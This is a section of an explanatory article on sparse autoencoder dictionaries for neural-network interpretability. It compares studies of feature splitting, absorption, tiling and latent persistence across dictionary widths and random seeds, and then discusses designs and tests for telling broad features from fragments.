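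The result changed when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature were sometimes strong and sometimes weak. The loss then stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which would be four for a circle. Both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders behaved this way. Earlier work found that feature strength varies in real networks, so Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the pessimistic scenario.

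The value of α is harder to estimate. The researchers ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fired and measured how steeply frequency fell with rank. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is −(1 + α), which gives an α of −0.43 or −0.26. A negative α can't continue indefinitely, because the frequencies would add up to infinity, but over this range it would put the dictionaries in the harmless regime. Both estimates are uncertain because tiling and absorption would change how often latents fire. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, gives an α between 0.07 and 0.34, above the 0.05 measured for hollow spheres.

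Tiling can also be checked directly, because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. If n latents evenly tile a circle, the cosine between neighbours is cos(360°/n), which exceeds 0.97 when n is at least 26. Michaud and colleagues found few pairs this close in Gemma Scope. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the neighbour was always dead, never firing in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile something before one latent in each pair died.

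A dictionary that Michaud and colleagues trained on the image classifier Inception-v1 had many more close pairs of latents. These could be tiles or duplicates, because an L1 penalty hardly discourages two latents from representing the same feature. The check can also miss tiles, since a high-dimensional sphere can hold thousands of latents without any two being very close. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way.

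### The case for stable features

Peng and colleagues argue that a wider dictionary mostly adds features. They suppose that a network builds its activation vectors from a fixed set of atomic features, using at most K of them at a time. Under their recovery principle, a dictionary too small for all the atomic features still learns the most frequent ones, and a wider dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones.

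The theorem behind this compares an atom's frequency with the total frequency of all the atoms that don't fit. If the dictionary has m latents, atom i is certain to have a matching latent if

pᵢ ≥ C × (p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + p₍ₘ₊₂₎ + …)

where C is a constant and the atoms are in order of frequency. With the power law above, the right-hand side falls as m^−α, so the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(α/(1+α)). For α = 0.5 this is the cube root of m, and ten times the width guarantees only about 2.2 times as many atoms. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the growth in Michaud and colleagues' pessimistic case. In simulations with known atoms, Peng and colleagues recovered far more than the theorem promises.

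The theorem also leaves out some causes of fragmentation. It assumes that features are discrete, that the autoencoder may use exactly K latents, and that only reconstruction error matters. It therefore excludes an L1 penalty, which rewards splitting.

Peng and colleagues tested the principle on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector: Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. For each model, they trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million texts, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. They allowed 32 active latents in the narrowest dictionaries and 128 in the two widest. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a match in every wider dictionary, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. Each latent in the wider dictionary could match only one in the narrower dictionary.

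| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second run of the same width, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary persisted. We would expect far fewer matches if widening a dictionary only cut every latent into smaller pieces. In the 32,768-latent dictionary, however, fewer than half persisted, even though each latent had fewer comparisons to pass because only two dictionaries were wider.

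The last column compares two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. It suggests that latents fail to persist for different reasons at different widths. At 512 latents, almost all reappeared in a second run but only 59% persisted in the wider dictionary, so the extra width must have changed many of them. At 32,768, barely half reappeared even at the same width, and widening the dictionary lost only slightly more latents than retraining it did.

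More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a latent's frequency predicted its persistence with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. The association was weaker in the narrowest dictionaries.

The researchers also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched from one collection to another, although some collections overlapped. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, the share was usually zero and never above 15%. Dictionaries therefore depend less on the training texts than principal components do.

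A wider dictionary can also correct a latent that looks too broad. In the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons. The widest dictionary had separate latents for these subjects, so part of the apparent breadth in the smaller dictionary came from mixing features that share a word.

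### Broad latents that disappear and return

If the recovery principle is right, a broad latent that splits should eventually return, because a wide enough dictionary has room for both the parent and its children. Peng and colleagues tested this on 200,000 English words, labelled by their first letter and first two letters. The table shows how often some of the Gemini latents fired on new words with each of those opening letters or pairs of letters.

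| Width | Latent | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | starts with a | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | starts with a | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | starts with ab | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 131,072 | starts with a | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | starts with ab | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

With 2,048 latents in the dictionary, the broad latent missed many words that start with "a", and narrower latents covered them instead. With 131,072 latents, the broad latent again covered all the words that start with "a", alongside the narrower latents. A researcher who studied only the 2,048-latent dictionary might have concluded that the model had no general feature for these words.

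However, the widest dictionary could also use 128 latents at once, four times as many as the dictionary with 2,048 latents. When Peng and colleagues trained the narrower dictionaries with 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that setting this limit too low may be the main cause of splitting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a higher limit prevents gaps than that width alone repairs them. It also means that we can't judge whether a dictionary is wide enough without considering how many latents it can use at once.

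The researchers ran the same kind of test on 69,182 cities, labelled by country and continent, and on about 123,000 species, labelled from kingdom down to genus. For each label, they chose the best latent and threshold on half of the data and computed the F1 score on the other half. The average F1 was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for both broad and specific labels. If broad features kept splitting as the dictionary grew, the score for broad labels should eventually have fallen. No dictionary detected continents reliably until the researchers embedded a question such as "what continent is Lima in" instead of the city's name.

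A theorem for such hierarchies states that a sufficiently wide dictionary recovers the firing patterns of both parents and children, but it depends on how strong a child can be. If a parent has strength p and its child has strength c, we can write their sum in two ways:

p × parent + c × child = (p − c) × parent + c × (parent + child)

The right-hand side is absorption. The parent latent's activation is p − c, so it is zero whenever the two strengths are equal. Latents can't have negative activations, so this version can't rebuild the vector perfectly when the child is stronger than the parent. The theorem assumes that this sometimes happens. If a child is never stronger than its parent, both versions rebuild every vector perfectly, so even without an L1 penalty, the training loss doesn't favor the version without gaps.

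### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose reached a less hopeful conclusion from dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. They matched latents between two dictionaries twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, trained on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

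Adding more runs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

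Paulo and Belrose report lower figures than Peng and colleagues partly because they used a stricter test. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They also studied embeddings of whole texts, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied activations at individual tokens inside a model. Both found less agreement between runs in wider dictionaries, which is consistent with common features being stable and rarer ones depending on the run.

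Training time may explain some of the disagreement between runs. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, as we would expect if the latents for rare features hadn't finished training. The rarest latents usually had no match, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than typical shared ones, so frequency doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Higher agreement doesn't mean that L1 dictionaries are more accurate, because two runs can make the same mistake. In the pet example, an L1 penalty would push both runs towards the same split pair.

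Absorption is probably not the main reason why runs with different seeds learn different latents. Allowing more active latents tends to reduce absorption, but Paulo and Belrose found that it also reduced the overlap between runs. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, the share of latents that persisted in the wider dictionaries fell from 73% to 59%. Raising the limit on active latents to close the gaps in broad latents may therefore make a dictionary less repeatable.

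### Dead latents, tissue types and feature counts

Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire, so they neither find new features nor split existing ones. Many latents in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. Peng and colleagues include dead latents in the dictionary's width, so these may explain some of the fall in persistence at a width of 32,768.

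In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained dictionaries on networks that outline tumours in brain scans. Narrower dictionaries had broader latents that were harder to interpret. Widening the dictionary made splitting more likely and gave each latent a clearer meaning. They chose 16 latents per activation dimension. At that width, each type of tissue had several latents, which differed in location, shape, size and depth within the brain.

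These latents could be separate features or fragments of one feature for the tissue. If several of them responded to successive depths, they might be tiles on a continuous feature for depth. Plotting each latent's activation against depth would help distinguish these possibilities. A clear description isn't enough to distinguish them, because "tumour tissue deep in the brain" would describe a tile just as well as a feature.

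They also trained a separate network and dictionary for each group of patients. The adult and child dictionaries shared 59% of their latents, compared with 36% for the dictionaries of adults with tumours and healthy people. They treated the remaining latents as specific to a group. But Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents between dictionaries trained on the same model and data with different seeds, so some of these may be due to the seed rather than the patients. Repeating the training on one group with new seeds would show how many latents differ because of the seed.

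Another approach is to count features at several dictionary widths and see whether the number levels off. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* did this for small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three simple tasks that each used four bits of input. The dictionaries had between 32 and 1,024 latents. The researchers computed an effective number of features from each latent's share of the total activation, similar to the effective number of classes.

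With an L1 strength λ of at least 0.1, the count levelled off as the dictionaries grew, though with λ = 10 most features disappeared. With λ = 0.01, the count kept rising, which the researchers attribute to splitting. The paper compares this rise to measuring a coastline, where a shorter ruler gives a longer length. A plateau suggests that the count reflects the network more than the size of the dictionary.

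But a plateau doesn't rule out splitting. In the pet example, the split pair has two equal shares, which give a count of 2. The three separate latents have shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter, which give a count of 2.8. The accurate dictionary therefore has the higher count, so a penalty strong enough to stop the count from rising could do so by favouring split latents. The tasks were also simple enough to limit the number of possible meaningful features, and language modelling isn't that simple.

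### Designs for keeping broad and narrow latents together

The Matryoshka autoencoder described earlier can prevent splitting because its first latents have to rebuild the input on their own. Its training adds up the errors of the first m₁ latents, the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_full‖²

Suppose the first group in the pet example has one latent and the full dictionary has three. If the first latent points along pet + cat, the first group reconstructs cat texts perfectly but has a squared error of at least 1.5 on dog texts, for an average of 0.75. A latent for the whole family gives an error of 0.5 on both cat and dog texts. The first group's error is therefore lowest when its latent fires on every pet, and the other two latents can add whatever distinguishes cats from dogs.

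This preserves the broad latent's firing pattern, but not necessarily its direction. The best first latent rebuilds pet + ½ cat + ½ dog, so amplifying it would also make the text slightly more about cats and dogs in particular. The second and third latents would point along cat − dog and dog − cat instead of cat and dog. Even so, the Matryoshka design scored best of the five in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

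A tree-structured autoencoder, or tree SAE, arranges its latents as parents and children. One rule that would prevent absorption is to let a child fire only when its parent does, so the lion latent could never fire without the L latent. This would work well if the tree matched the network's own hierarchy. If training put a latent under the wrong parent, the rule would force that parent to fire on inputs where it doesn't belong, and the parent's measured breadth would be too large instead of too small.

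Peng and colleagues argue that wide ordinary dictionaries with a suitable limit on active latents reduce the need for such designs. In the widest Gemini dictionary, they found 114,762 pairs in which a broad latent was active on at least about 70% of a narrower latent's firings. One chain ran from music to jazz to John Coltrane, and another from food to potatoes to hash browns. This is good evidence that broad and narrow latents can coexist without a built-in hierarchy, but the 70% threshold would have excluded the pairs with the most severe absorption.

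### Testing whether a latent is a fragment

A researcher can start by comparing a narrow latent's decoder direction with those of related latents. In the pet example, the fragments pet + cat and pet + dog have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the pet direction, while separate latents for cat and dog have a cosine of 0. Peng and colleagues compared 22 Gemini latents for words that start with "a". Their median cosine was 0.14 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.01 in the one with 131,072, so the narrow latents in the larger dictionary no longer seem to contain a shared direction.

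The comparison should include the broad latent, because narrower latents can point in similar directions even when the broad latent is intact. For example, a dictionary can rebuild the same vectors if the pet latent fires twice as strongly and the other two latents point along cat − pet and dog − pet. Like the fragments, these two have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, but their cosine with pet is −0.71. The fragments, which fire in place of the pet latent, each have a cosine of +0.71 with it.

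The next test is whether the latent persists across widths and seeds. Comparing only directions can make a latent seem more stable than it is. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the Gemini latent for words that start with "a" still pointed mostly in the same direction as its counterpart in the widest dictionary, even though it missed about three-quarters of the words that start with "ab".

Latents that tile a circle can pass for the same reason. Suppose two runs each put eight latents evenly around a circle, and the second set is rotated by half the gap between latents. Every latent then has a partner 22.5° away, with a cosine of 0.92, even though the two runs divide the circle in different places.

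Comparing firing patterns is more sensitive than comparing directions. If a latent fires at a fixed strength on one-eighth of the circle, and its closest counterpart in a wider dictionary fires on half of that arc, their activations have a correlation of 0.68. Peng and colleagues also measured persistence this way, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents passed, even though the widest dictionary had 32 times as many. Tiles that became shorter with every increase in width would have failed, so these results are better evidence against widespread tiling than the matching directions are.

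These models may still have continuous features. Peng and colleagues gave the Gemini model the 366 dates of a leap year and found that twelve latents related to months were enough to recover the shape the dates form in the model's activations. They interpret the months as atomic features whose pattern of activity produces the shape. The twelve latents could also be tiles of a continuous feature that fall on months because people write dates that way. So a latent that persists is repeatable, but it may be part of a larger feature.

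The last test is to merge the suspected fragments and see whether the description becomes simpler. Replacing the two pet fragments with one latent for the whole family raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5, a quarter of each vector's squared length. The merged latent keeps most of the information but loses the difference between cats and dogs, and restoring that difference takes more latents. Whether the resulting set is simpler than the original pair depends on whether one counts the latents in the dictionary or those active at once.

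Inputs where the parts occur separately can settle the question. One latent for "tree beside a pavement" works well until the dictionary has to describe a tree in a field, when separate latents for trees and pavements become simpler. Similarly, a latent for crossed sevens could be a fragment of the latent for 7s or could represent the crossbar itself. Some people also cross the letter z, so if the network reads letters too and the latent fires on a crossed z, it represents more than a kind of seven. This test doesn't work for the cat example, because every cat in it is also a pet.

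Merging tiles should preserve the reconstruction with fewer directions. The 24 latents on the circle can become four, and the error stays at zero. But the total activation rises from about 1.006 to 1.27, so the merge would increase the training loss of an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. Reconstruction error and the number of directions are therefore better measures of a merge than training loss, which includes the same penalty that produced the tiles.
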